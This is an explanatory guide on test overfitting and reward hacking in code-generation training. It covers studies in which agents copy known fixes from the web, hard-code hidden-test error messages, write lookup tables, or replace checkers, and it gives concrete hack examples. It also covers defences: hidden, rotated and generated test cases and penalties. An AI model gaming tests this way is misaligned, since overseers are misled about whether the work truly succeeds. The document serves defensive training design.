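Programs that pass the available tests but fail others were a problem before language models wrote code. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) studied two automatic repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair. Both try many small edits to a faulty program until it passes every test they are given. GenProg combines and mutates promising edits, while TrpAutoRepair tries single edits at random.

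The researchers used 998 faulty programs from an introductory programming course whose assignments each take only 13 to 24 lines to solve. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and a program called KLEE generated the other to exercise every branch of a correct solution. The tools repaired programs using the instructor's tests, and the researchers then ran KLEE's tests on the repaired programs.

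Both tools accepted only repairs that passed every test they had used, but the median repair from either tool passed just 75 percent of the independent tests. If a program already passed most of the instructor's tests, the tools were more likely to break its behavior on the independent tests than to improve it. Selecting repairs that passed was enough to produce overfitting, even though neither tool reads the tests or has any concept of cheating. Reinforcement learning also selects answers by their test results.

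When Smith and colleagues gave the repair tools only a quarter, half or three-quarters of the instructor's tests, the repairs passed fewer of the independent tests on average. Repairs guided by the instructor's tests also did much better on independent tests than repairs guided by KLEE's, even though KLEE's tests covered every branch of the reference solution. For the shop, this favors hidden cases that a person writes from each part of the pricing rule over cases that a tool generates from existing code.

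The students' own corrections also overfitted, and the repair tools did no worse than the students. The students never saw the instructor's tests. After each submission, the course software told them only how many tests had run and how many had passed, the same information as a fractional reward on hidden cases. Some of their programs still passed all of those tests and failed independent ones. Hiding the tests kept the students from copying expected outputs, but it didn't make the tests cover more of the assignment.

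### Test overfitting on SWE-bench

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) studied the same problem with language models on 449 software issues. One system wrote a fix for each issue, and another wrote a test from the issue's description. SWE-bench's own tests stayed hidden until the end. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, 229 fixes passed the generated test, but 50 of them (21.8 percent) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 33.0 percent of the fixes that passed the generated test failed the hidden ones.

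When a fix failed the generated test, the researchers then let the model revise the fix or the test for up to 15 rounds. Claude Sonnet 3.7 produced 22 more fixes that passed the generated test, but 14 of them failed the hidden evaluation. The overall overfitting rate rose to 25.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 35.9 percent for GPT-4o.

In one of these issues, Django, a Python web framework, displayed stored data in Python's notation instead of JSON, a common data format. The revised fix converted the data to JSON and passed the generated test, which contained one simple value. It failed the hidden tests, which covered further cases, including data that JSON can't represent. The fix contained no value copied from the test and looks like a genuine but incomplete attempt at a solution. Ahmed and colleagues didn't separate faulty fixes from weak generated tests, so their rates don't measure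 special-casing.

They also tried hiding the generated test during revision. The table shows how many revised fixes passed the generated test under each condition, and how many of those failed the hidden evaluation.

| What the model saw during revision | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The test and details of its failure | 14 of 22 failed | 13 of 22 failed |
| Details of the failure, but not the test | 13 of 18 failed | 12 of 17 failed |
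| Only whether the test passed | 8 of 14 failed | 11 of 16 failed |

Hiding the test didn't clearly lower the share that overfitted, and it slightly reduced the number of successful fixes, though the samples are too small to rank the three conditions. The process kept revising until the generated test passed, so that test shaped the result whether or not the model could read it. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the hidden cases shape the policy in the same way. A customer who wants an independent measure of success therefore needs another set of cases that are neither in the prompt nor used in the reward.

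### What hiding costs

Hiding test cases makes ambiguous tasks unfair because the model can't see how the customer interprets them. For example, a function might apply "Members get a further 5%" only to orders of $100 or more. If a hidden case expects the discount on a member's $40 order, an all-or-nothing reward gives this function zero, the same as one that is simply broken, so training doesn't distinguish between them.

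Training can still resolve the ambiguity if the policy sometimes chooses the reading that the shop intended, because that reading earns more reward and becomes more common. The policy has then learned how this shop interprets this sentence, which may be of little use on the next task. If the policy never chooses the intended reading, every answer in the group fails under an all-or-nothing reward, so training has nothing to reinforce.

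Some tests require conventions that nobody could infer from the task, such as the misspelled message in the dataset-deletion task. Even a perfect programmer would fail such a test if it were hidden. Researchers call these tests overspecified, and *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) is about detecting them in benchmarks modeled on SWE-bench. The discount function could fail just as arbitrarily, for instance by returning the text "$37.50" where the grader expected the number 37.5.

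Ahmed and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much hiding tests lowers performance. When they showed the models the benchmark's own tests during revision, the number of issues that Claude Sonnet 3.7 resolved rose from 229 to 243 out of 449, or about 3 percentage points. A fix also had to pass older tests of existing behavior to count as resolved, so special-casing alone is unlikely to explain the gain. The gain is small for a model that could read the exact tests it had to pass. But SWE-bench Verified is a selection of higher-quality tasks, and a customer's first draft of a prompt may leave out much more.

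Hiding test cases also makes rewards rarer. Suppose that 2 percent of the policy's answers are general solutions, 10 percent are lookups and the rest fail. If the grader scores the printed cases, 12 percent of answers pass, and about 64 percent of groups of eight contain at least one success. If the grader scores only hidden cases, the share of groups with a success falls to about 15 percent. Most of the lost signal was harmful, because five out of six successes were lookups. But the training job still has to generate many more groups that teach the model nothing.

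Raising the group size to 16, the most that Bedrock allows, brings the share of groups with at least one success back to about 28 percent. Partial credit on hidden cases would help more, and it is safer than partial credit on printed cases because code that only looks up the printed answers would earn little. An answer with the wrong membership rule would earn 0.9 for real progress. The customer can also begin with supervised fine-tuning, as AWS recommends for models that earn no reward.

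### Stating the conventions and showing unscored examples

The customer can avoid much of the unfairness by putting in words whatever the hidden cases assume. The shop's prompt could add:

```
total is in dollars, and member is True or False.
The members' 5% applies to orders of any size and is 5% of the full total.
The $50 cap applies to members and non-members alike.
Return the discount as a number, in dollars.
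```

These four lines settle every misreading of the rule in the earlier tables without revealing an expected output. A careful reader could still miss one of them, and a specification can contain gaps that its author doesn't notice. The shop can therefore add worked examples that the grader never uses:

```
discount(60, True) = 3
discount(200, True) = 30
discount(900, False) = 50
```

The first example shows that members get 5 percent on small orders. The second rules out taking the members' discount off the already reduced price, which would give $29. The third shows that the cap applies to non-members. None of these orders is among the shop's ten cases, so all ten can stay hidden.

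This works better than printing three of the ten cases and grading on the other seven, which left members' small orders without a hidden check. With the new examples, a function that gives members nothing below $100 will still fail at $40, even if it has a special branch for $60. In general, each behavior shown in an example should also have a hidden case with a different input.

Unscored examples need little upkeep, but the shop has to keep them out of the grader. If someone later copies the prompt's examples into `test_cases` to enlarge the set, code that just looks up the answers earns reward again. A short check before each job could compare the two lists for overlap. If an agent works with files, the hidden cases also have to stay outside any folder it can open, and the grader should restore the original visible tests before running them.

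### When the answer is available elsewhere

Hiding the tests doesn't help if the agent can find a finished solution. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, investigated this on SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks come from real software projects. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) reports the company's review of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. A language model read each task and the full record of the attempt, without knowing whether the attempt had passed, and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known fix.

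In 57 percent of attempts, the agent found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9 percent, it searched the project's version history for the later change that fixed the bug. Among successful attempts, 63 percent had retrieved the fix. A few agents reached the tests themselves. One found a web page that exposed a task's hidden tests and reference solution, and another obtained hidden test files and hard-coded the error message they required.

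Cursor then built a stricter setup that removed the version history before the agent started and restored it only for scoring. It also blocked network access except to a list of sites that supply software packages. The table shows the share of tasks passed before and after these changes.

| Model and benchmark | Standard setup | Strict setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
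| Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5, SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, had the largest drop in the study. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by less than one point on both benchmarks.

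The drop is much smaller than the rate of retrieval would suggest. If 63 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro involved retrieval, those successes account for about 55 of its 87 points, yet it lost only 14 points in the strict setup. The model could apparently solve most of those tasks itself but looked up the answers anyway. This estimate is rough because the network block may also have prevented legitimate uses of the web and because, as Jain notes, retrieval rates depend on the prompt. Telling the model to keep working without stopping led to more retrieval attempts.

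A retrieved fix, unlike a lookup table, is usually a correct, general program, so it would pass any number of well-chosen hidden cases. Strengthening the hidden set therefore doesn't discourage retrieval. In training, rewarding retrieved fixes would teach the policy to search for existing ones, which fails on a bug nobody has fixed before.

Telling models not to cheat doesn't reliably stop them. *ProgramBench* (2026), which asks agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch, gave some models internet access and told them that cheating was not allowed. A panel of nine language-model judges flagged cheating in 36 percent of attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21 percent by Claude Opus 4.6, 20 percent by Gemini 3 Flash and 1 percent by GPT-5 mini.

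Newer models may search for answers less often. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reviewed five sets of agent tasks and found that confirmed reward hacking generally increased with each model release until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, when it fell. The largest falls were on SWE-bench Pro. The runs differed in whether agents could reach the web or the version history, so the trend doesn't establish what caused these changes.

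The shop's policy returns text and has no web access or files, so it can't use these routes. An agent trained inside the shop's own code repository could. An old version of the discount function, or a later commit that corrects it, would give the agent everything it needs to pass the hidden cases. The shop would have to remove the function's history and any copies elsewhere in the code, as well as keep the ten cases out of the prompt.

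## How does rotating test cases work, and how large must the pool be?

If the hidden test cases are fixed, a function can earn reward at every training step by passing the same few cases. Rotation changes the cases during training, so a function that works only for some inputs will eventually be tested on others and lose reward. The grader either draws the cases from a case pool, meaning its full stock of test cases, or creates new ones.

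### Three ways to change the cases

The simplest method is to draw a random subset from a fixed pool. The shop could write 100 test cases instead of ten, and the grader could use ten of them at each step. The shop can check every expected output in advance, but the grader will keep reusing the same cases.

A grader can avoid this repetition by generating new inputs and getting the expected outputs from a trusted reference solution, such as the pricing code that already runs on the shop's website. A customer with a working solution doesn't need a model to write that function, but may want to train the model on many solved tasks to prepare it for unsolved ones. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built generators for 11,690 programming-competition problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a generator program and about 20 commands that set the size and type of input.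 A new random seed gives a new input, and reusing a seed reproduces its input, so a customer can reconstruct any test that an answer failed.

A grader can also alter existing cases, which is easiest when the effect on the output is known. Shuffling a list doesn't change how it looks once sorted, and Helff and colleagues could rename trains without changing the right rule. Changed orders would need new expected outputs. Unchecked changes can also break the task's rules. Many tests in the CodeContests dataset were made by mutating existing inputs. When Wang, Liu and colleagues improved the dataset, they wrote programs to check these inputs against each problem's constraints, and only 67 percent of 1.18 million cases passed.

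### What a lookup earns from a random draw

Suppose the pool has N cases, the grader draws m of them, and a lookup gets s of the N right. There are C(N, m) equally likely draws, where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from N. Of these, C(s, m) contain only cases that the lookup gets right, so

chance of passing all m = C(s, m) / C(N, m)

The table shows the results for a pool of 100 cases.

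| Cases the lookup gets right | Average fractional reward | Passes all 10 drawn | Passes all 20 drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 0.06% | almost never |
| 80 | 80% | 9.5% | 0.7% |
| 90 | 90% | 33% | 9.5% |
| 95 | 95% | 58% | 32% |

A lookup that stores s of the pool's N cases gets an average fractional reward of s/N, however many cases the grader draws. Rotating cases within a fixed pool therefore doesn't reduce that average. Each extra case the lookup stores adds 1/N, or one percentage point here.

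Under an all-or-nothing reward, a policy that has memorized few test cases gains almost nothing by memorizing one more. Going from 50 memorized cases to 51 raises the chance of a full reward from 0.06 to 0.07 percent, while going from 90 to 91 raises it from 33 to 37 percent.

The count s includes lucky guesses. In a yes/no task with balanced outputs, a lookup that stores 50 cases and answers "yes" to all others gets about 75 of 100 right. It passes a draw of ten about 5 percent of the time, 80 times as often as a lookup with no useful fallback.

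Rotation can still reinforce a lookup that covers most of the pool. Take the earlier group of eight answers, with one general solution, two lookups and five failures. When both lookups pass, each gets an advantage of +1.29, and when both fail, each gets −0.38. If they store the same 90 cases, their average advantage is

0.33 × 1.29 − 0.67 × 0.38 ≈ +0.17

The general solution averages +2.20, so its probability rises much faster, but the lookups also become more likely. With 80 stored cases, the lookups' average advantage is −0.22, and it reaches zero at about 87.

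### How large the pool should be

A lookup table that covers 90 percent of a pool passes about a third of all ten-case draws, whether the pool has 100 cases or 10,000. A larger pool helps because the policy has to memorize more cases to cover 90 percent of it, and because training repeats each case less often.

If the shop trains on 100 reworded rows for three epochs, and the grader draws ten test cases each time it scores a response group, the grader makes 300 draws, for a total of 3,000 case uses, counting repeats.

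| Cases in the pool | Average number of draws that use each case |
|---|---|
| 10 | 300 |
| 100 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 3 |
| 3,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 |

A cautious target is a pool as large as the total number of uses, so that each case appears about once. The discount function probably needs far fewer cases, since the policy never sees the hidden orders and would have trouble memorizing even 30 of them. A larger pool, or newly generated cases, matters more when the outputs are easy to guess or the cases could leak. For instance, a shop that also rotates the examples in its prompt should draw them from a separate pool, because otherwise the prompts will gradually expose the cases that later steps use for scoring.

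Rotation can make some partial solutions harder to catch. If only five of the 100 cases are large enough to reach the $50 cap, the function without a cap gets the other 95 right and passes 58 percent of random ten-case draws. It always fails the original ten cases. The shop can fix this by including at least one case for each part of the pricing rule in every draw.

### Why a response group should share one draw

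Random draws add noise to the reward, and the noise does the most harm when answers in the same response group are tested on different cases. Suppose two answers contain the same function, which passes 90 of the 100 cases in the pool. If each answer is tested on its own draw of ten and rewarded only for passing all ten, their rewards differ 44 percent of the time. When that happens, the update makes one answer more likely and the other less likely, although their code is identical.

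Fractional rewards have the same problem. With separate draws, about 15 percent of the time a function that gets 80 cases right scores higher than one that gets 90 right. With a shared draw, identical functions always score the same, and if the weaker function fails every case that the stronger one fails, it can never score higher.

A shared draw still leaves some noise. If the draw is easy, all the nearly correct functions in the group may pass, so the model learns nothing about their mistakes at that step. But later draws will expose those mistakes.

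When Mistral trained its first reasoning model, the grader randomly selected 20 tests for each programming problem and used the same 20 for the whole response group (*Magistral*, 2025). An answer earned 0.1 for following the required format and another 0.9 if its code passed every test. The report doesn't explain why the whole group uses the same tests, and its experiments don't compare random selection with a fixed set.

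Mistral compared scoring rules in a 250-step experiment on a 24-billion-parameter model. With a fractional reward, far fewer groups lacked a learning signal, so training discarded only about a third as much data. But the model did 2 percent worse on LiveCodeBench. Mistral suggests that fractional rewards may give a false signal to incorrect solutions.

Some older evidence on random draws comes from genetic programming, which evolves programs by changing and recombining the ones that score best. In 1994, Chris Gathercole and Peter Ross tried evaluating programs on subsets of the training cases to save time. Purely random subsets occasionally did nearly as well as the full set. Subsets that favored difficult and neglected cases did better than the full set in less than a fifth of the time. In 2012, Ivo Gonçalves and colleagues tested random subsets as a remedy for overfitting. The subsets reduced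 overfitting on all three datasets and improved results on unseen data for two. These programs were formulas fitted to numerical data, so the results support drawing test cases at random but don't show how large the pool must be for a language model.

### Wrong outputs and missing inputs

A large pool is harder to check than ten handwritten cases. If five of the expected outputs in a pool of 100 are wrong, a correct function fails 42 percent of draws of ten and 68 percent of draws of 20. Larger draws are better at catching lookups, but they also fail correct functions more often when the pool contains mistakes.

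A reference solution makes the expected outputs consistent, but not necessarily right. If the shop's pricing code applied the $50 cap only to members, every generated case would repeat that mistake and training would teach it to the model. The shop should check the reference solution against its ten handwritten cases first.

Comparing several solutions can reveal mistakes that would go unnoticed with only one. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) ran up to eight human-written programs on the generated inputs for each competition problem and kept the outputs if two programs agreed on more than 90 percent of the inputs. Mistral discarded tests on which its collected solutions disagreed too much. If the solutions agreed with one another but none matched the expected output, Mistral replaced that output with their most common answer. Both methods fail if the solutions share a mistake.

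Bad tests can make a problem impossible to learn from. For over 4,000 of the 10,166 problems that Wang, Liu and colleagues checked, the original CodeContests tests rejected at least 90 percent of correct submissions. The causes included invalid inputs and tests that accepted only one answer when a problem had several right ones.

Even valid random inputs may test the wrong things. He et al. give the example of adding up the distances from every node in a tree to its root. A slow program that retraces the path from each node handles random trees quickly, because they are usually shallow. It takes too long only on trees with a special shape, such as one long chain.

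The discount function has a simpler version of this problem. If the shop draws order totals evenly between $0 and $1,000, about 58 percent of orders reach the cap, so a function that always returns $50 earns about 0.58 under a fractional reward. Almost no order comes to exactly $100, so the tests would rarely catch a function that starts the 10 percent discount just above $100 instead of at $100.

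To deal with this, He and colleagues have a language model write a separate input generator for each output when a task has a few possible outputs, such as yes and no. They also have it describe plausible wrong programs and write generators for inputs that would make them fail. The model calls cost an average of $0.23 per problem. *AutoCode* (2025), another system for competition problems, likewise combines varied generators with a validator that keeps malformed inputs from making correct programs fail.

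### How often generated tests accept wrong programs

He et al. compared their tests with those from CodeContests and TACO, two collections of competition problems. They had the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write ten programs for each of 1,253 problems, then used the competition sites' official tests or verdicts to find out which programs were correct.

| Tests | Wrong programs among those accepted | The same, on the hardest problems | Correct programs rejected |
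|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 39% | 82% | 21% |
| CodeContests | 48% | 89% | 14% |
| Inputs written directly by a model | 58% | 92% | 8% |
| All of He and colleagues' tests | 21% | 44% | 8% |

The rates on the hardest problems can be high even if the tests reject most wrong programs. If a policy writes two correct programs and 98 wrong ones, tests that accept a tenth of the wrong ones will accept about ten, five times the number of correct ones. Most of the reward on a task that the policy can rarely solve can therefore go to wrong programs.

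The advantage of He and colleagues' tests was smaller for programs by stronger authors. Among the GPT-4o programs that passed, 7 percent were wrong with their tests and 12 percent with TACO's. Among the human submissions that passed, 21 percent were wrong with their tests and 19 percent with TACO's, though TACO's tests also rejected more correct programs.

Other papers measure the share of all wrong programs that pass. *CodeHacker* (2026) examined 2,000 problems and found that the CodeContests tests accepted 22 to 24 percent of wrong programs, even with invalid inputs removed. *Themis* (Ye, Liu et al., AAAI 2026) used language models to write input generators and validators for TACO's problems. With the best model, the generated tests accepted 4.4 percent of wrong programs, compared with 10.7 percent for TACO's own tests.

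Running every generated test on every answer would make training slow, so Ye and colleagues also shrank the suites. They had models of different sizes imitate programmers of varying skill, then kept the tests that exposed mistakes in the resulting programs, along with the longest and shortest inputs. This cut the suites to about a fifth of their size, or around 20 tests per problem, while the share of wrong programs accepted rose only from 4.4 to 5.3 percent. They generated the wrong programs for this measurement the same way as the ones they used to choose the tests, so the smaller suites may be worse at catching other mistakes.

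Better tests led to modest gains in training:

| Model and measure | Original tests | Generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 105 LiveCodeBench problems (He and colleagues) | 37.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, average of three benchmarks (Ye and colleagues) | 57.9% | 59.4% |
| A 32-billion-parameter model, medium LiveCodeBench problems (Wang, Liu and colleagues) | 78.6% | 81.2% |

Before training, Qwen3-4B solved 38.5 percent, so training on TACO's tests made it slightly worse. Ye and colleagues saw a similar drop after training on random problems from KodCode, a dataset with weak tests. The training reward quickly approached 1 because wrong programs passed, and the model's benchmark average fell from 57.2 to 56.7 percent. None of these experiments isolates the effect of changing the tests during training or measures special-casing.

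### Training a test writer against the coder

Some systems produce new cases by training a second model to find mistakes. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a coder and a test writer that start from the same model. At each step, the coder writes eight solutions to a problem. The test writer reads each solution and writes eight sets of five tests for it. A reference solution is then used to correct any wrong expected outputs. The coder earns more reward for passing more tests, and the test writer earns more for writing valid tests that the coder fails.

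In one example, the coder's solution had to find sets of three numbers that add up to zero. It passed the original tests but mishandled duplicate sets. The trained test writer learned to use lists with many repeated numbers, such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which exposed the bug.

The solutions in a response group get different tests because the test writer targets each solution separately. Two features limit the resulting noise. The reward averages the results of all eight new test sets, and once the coder has failed some tests on a problem, half of the reward comes from a stored list of those failed tests, which is the same for every solution. A test leaves the list when the coder passes it.

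The table shows the average scores of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three coding benchmarks after training.

| Source of the tests | Average score |
|---|---|
| The dataset's own fixed tests | 56.2% |
| Fixed tests from the trained test writer | 56.8% |
| New tests throughout training | 57.0% |
| New tests, without the stored failures | 55.8% |
| New tests from a writer that can't read the code | 55.0% |

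A fixed set of tests from the trained writer did almost as well as new tests throughout training, so most of the small improvement came from better tests. Without the stored failures, new tests did worse than the dataset's fixed ones, which suggests keeping some cases constant while others change. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the full method beat the dataset's fixed tests by only 0.4 points. The paper describes those tests as human-annotated, but they come from KodCode. He and colleagues list KodCode among datasets whose problems, solutions and tests all come from language models, so human-written tests might have been harder to beat.

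Related systems choose tests in other ways. *EvolveCoder* (2026) uses sampled solutions to refine its tests and, in one stage, keeps a new test only if at least one solution passes it and at least one fails. Such a test is likely to provide a learning signal for a group of responses, but the solution that passes could be the wrong one. *MIST-RL* (2026) trains a test-writing model to catch more of the bugs deliberately inserted into code while using fewer tests.

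These methods still need a trusted source of answers. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, points out that the UTRL system still uses reference programs in training. Another system, CURE, doesn't need reference code but relies on known-good tests to label the programs it generates. The shop has an easier option because its whole pricing rule fits in a few lines of reference code.

### Setting it up on a hosted service

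On OpenAI's service, the grader can generate new orders itself. OpenAI gives each grading run two minutes, two processor cores and 2 gigabytes of memory, which is plenty for a function this small. The sketch below combines the shop's ten handwritten cases with 200 new orders:

```python
import random, time

def reference(total, member):
    rate = (0.10 if total >= 100 else 0) + (0.05 if member else 0)
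    return min(total * rate, 50)

def make_cases(item):
    period = int(time.time() // 600)              # changes every 10 minutes
    rng = random.Random(f"{item['row_id']}-{period}")
    cases = [(*c["input"], c["expected_output"]) for c in item["test_cases"]]
    bands = [(1, 9999), (10000, 33333), (33334, 50000), (50001, 100000)]
    for low, high in bands:                       # order totals in cents
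        for member in (True, False):
            for _ in range(25):
                total = rng.randint(low, high) / 100
                cases.append((total, member, reference(total, member)))
    rng.shuffle(cases)
    return cases

def grade(sample, item):
    cases = make_cases(item)
    scope = {}
    exec(sample["output_text"], scope)
    for total, member, expected in cases:
        if abs(scope["discount"](total, member) - expected) > 0.006:
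            return 0.0
    return 1.0
```

The four bands cover orders below $100, orders below both caps, orders on which only members reach the cap, and orders on which both members and non-members reach it. Each band supplies 25 orders by members and 25 by non-members, so a function without a cap fails every time. The handwritten cases include orders of exactly $100, which random draws would almost always miss. Shuffling the cases prevents a function from passing by counting its calls.

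The grader scores one answer at a time and doesn't receive the training step number. An unpredictable seed would test each answer in a group on different orders, but a seed based only on the row's ID would give each row the same orders in every epoch. The sketch therefore combines the ID, a field the shop adds to each row, with the current ten-minute period. Answers in the same group will still get different orders if they are graded in different periods. With 25 orders in each category, this matters only for rare mistakes.

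Random orders can also produce fractions of a cent, which the handwritten cases avoid. A member's 5 percent discount on $33.30 is $1.665, which a correct function may leave unrounded or round to the nearest cent. The original grader rejected any difference of half a cent or more, so it could reject the rounded answer. The sketch allows slightly more than half a cent, and the prompt should also specify how to round.

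The answer's code runs in the same process as the grader, so it could in principle find `reference` in memory and call it. A stricter grader would run the answer in a separate process and give it only the inputs.

On Amazon Bedrock, the shop could instead keep a large pool in a database and have its Lambda function fetch the test cases currently in use. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* shows that the function receives a list of answers, but doesn't specify whether a list contains a whole response group. A scheduled program could therefore draw new cases every ten minutes and save them for all calls in that period. Lambda functions stop after three seconds by default, but the shop can raise this limit to 15 minutes if fetching the cases and running the code takes longer.

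## Does special-casing spread to other tasks, and can training discourage it while the cases stay visible?

Hiding or rotating test cases isn't always practical. An agent that works on existing software usually has to read the project's tests, and some customers have too few cases to hold any back. These customers can still try to discourage special-casing during training. Doing so may matter beyond the task being trained, because a model that learns to write lookup tables for discounts might also write them for shipping fees.

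### How a few bad demonstrations grow

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied both problems in *Countdown-Code* using an arithmetic puzzle. The model must reach a target number using each of a few given numbers exactly once. For example, given 2, 3 and 4 and a target of 14, it could answer 2 + 3 × 4.

The puzzle comes as two files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other contains a short program that checks the answer. The model returns edited versions of both, and its reward depends on the checker it returns. It can get the reward by replacing the checker with one that accepts everything, or by changing the target to a number it can reach. The researchers also check each answer against the original puzzle, and count it as a hack if it passes the returned checker but doesn't solve the original puzzle.

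To prepare models for reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned them on solutions written by o4-mini. They collected about 16,000 and kept the 15,599 that passed the returned checker. About 1.2 percent of these, or fewer than 200, were hacks, which o4-mini sometimes wrote when it couldn't find a solution. The filter kept them because it used the same checker that the hacks exploited.

Without these demonstrations, only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained the other models on the demonstrations before reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80 to 90 percent during training, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended at 96 percent. As they hacked more, these two models solved fewer puzzles honestly. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked, and two smaller models stayed below 20 percent.

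A second experiment varied the share of hacks in a fixed set of 2,000 demonstrations. Three models with about 3 billion parameters each began hacking later when 5 percent of the demonstrations were hacks than when 10 or 20 percent were. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80 percent at all three shares. Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19 percent with the smallest share and at roughly half with the larger ones.

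The shop could make the same mistake if it followed AWS's advice to begin with supervised fine-tuning. Suppose it has a stronger model write discount functions, with all ten cases in the prompt, and keeps every function that passes them. Any lookup tables would pass and end up in the demonstrations. The shop could remove most of these tables by first running the functions on a few new orders and discarding those that fail.

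### From editing the checker to copying outputs

Khalifa and colleagues next tested whether special-casing carried over to ordinary programming. They used HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, and LeetCodeDataset, a collection of harder problems. The models could read up to three test cases per problem, and the rest were hidden. A language model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether each solution had copied values from the visible cases or returned a constant chosen to pass them.

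The table shows confirmed hacks as a share of the solutions that passed the visible cases.

| Model | HumanEval, before any training | HumanEval, after both stages | LeetCodeDataset, after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | not stated | 17% | 10% |

Qwen3-8B was still at 3 percent after the demonstrations, so most of its increase came from reinforcement learning.

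The kind of hack changed too. In the puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had almost always replaced the checker. In one HumanEval task, it had to write a function that returns a number's largest divisor other than the number itself. The visible cases were 3 and 7, which both give 1, so it wrote a function that always returns 1, with a comment about overriding the implementation to pass the test. Qwen3-8B had to sum a list of numbers after squaring or cubing the entries at certain positions. It wrote a branch for each of the two visible lists and returned 0 for all others.

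Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit the reward rather than one particular trick. The results fit that explanation, but the judge looked only for copied values and convenient constants, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the models also tried to replace the HumanEval tests. The HumanEval prompt also closely resembled the puzzle prompt. It presented two files, asked for edited versions of both, and told the model that it would earn a reward only if the test passed. The habit might spread less to tasks that look different.

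The denominator could exaggerate the increase, because the rate also rises if a model solves fewer problems honestly. This probably explains only a small part of the increase. If Qwen2.5-Coder-7B started with 4 hacks for every 96 honest passes, the honest passes would have to fall to about 6 for the rate to reach 41 percent without any additional hacks.

The judge is another source of uncertainty. Its agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across models and benchmarks. On HumanEval solutions from the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the judge matched the human labels 80 percent of the time, so the 4 percent starting rate is uncertain. Agreement was 96 percent after reinforcement learning, which makes the 41 percent figure more dependable.

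Other experiments also found that hacking can spread. Khursheed and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b cheated far more on altered LiveCodeBench problems after training in environments it could game. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tested fine-tuned models on types of exploit absent from their fine-tuning data. One type replaced real functionality with a mock version, and two models showed some ability to find it only after fine-tuning.

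Hacks can also spread between models without further training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave models ten reference programs, written for other tasks by an agent that had learned to tamper with the test software's configuration. Claude Opus 4.7 then produced confirmed hacks in 85 percent of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17 percent and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 percent. These hacks made failing tests appear to pass, so the rates don't show whether lookup tables would spread as easily. Configuration files look like reusable parts of a project, whereas a table of discounts is of little use for another task.

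### Penalties and filtered data

Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after it had seen the contaminated demonstrations, including a lower reward for hacks. An honest solution still earned 1 and a failure 0, but a hack earned 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, depending on the penalty. All three penalties brought hacking below 20 percent, and larger penalties reduced it more. The model also solved more puzzles honestly.

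Increasing the penalty also reduced hacking on programming tasks, from 38 to 15 percent on HumanEval and from 14 to 3 percent on LeetCodeDataset. Since these runs all began with the same demonstrations, this is good evidence that rewarding hacks in the puzzle caused much of the hacking elsewhere.

It may seem surprising that the penalties worked, since a hack still earned more than a failure. The earlier group of one general solution, two lookups and five failures helps explain this. Suppose the shop has printed all its test cases and a detector catches both lookups:

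| Reward for a detected lookup | Advantage of the general solution | Advantage of each lookup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| 0.75 | +1.68 | +1.07 |
| 0.5 | +2.12 | +0.71 |
| 0.25 | +2.50 | +0.19 |
| 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

Even with a reward of only 0.25 for lookups, the update makes them more likely in this group. Their advantage turns negative only once the group's average reward rises above 0.25, which happens as the policy finds more honest solutions. On a task too hard for the policy, that may never happen. As with partial credit, if a lookup is the only rewarded answer in its group, reducing its reward doesn't weaken the update towards it. A reward of 0 for detected special-casing avoids this problem, provided the detector rarely flags honest answers.

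Hacks were easy to detect in the puzzle because every one changed a file in a way the rules didn't allow, so comparing the returned files with the originals would catch them. A lookup table for the discount function doesn't change any test files, so the shop would need one of the less certain methods for telling special-casing from honest mistakes.

When Khalifa and colleagues filtered the hacks out of the demonstrations before supervised fine-tuning, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles honestly, more than with any other remedy. The customer has to verify the demonstrations only once, before training, whereas a penalty requires checking every answer during training.

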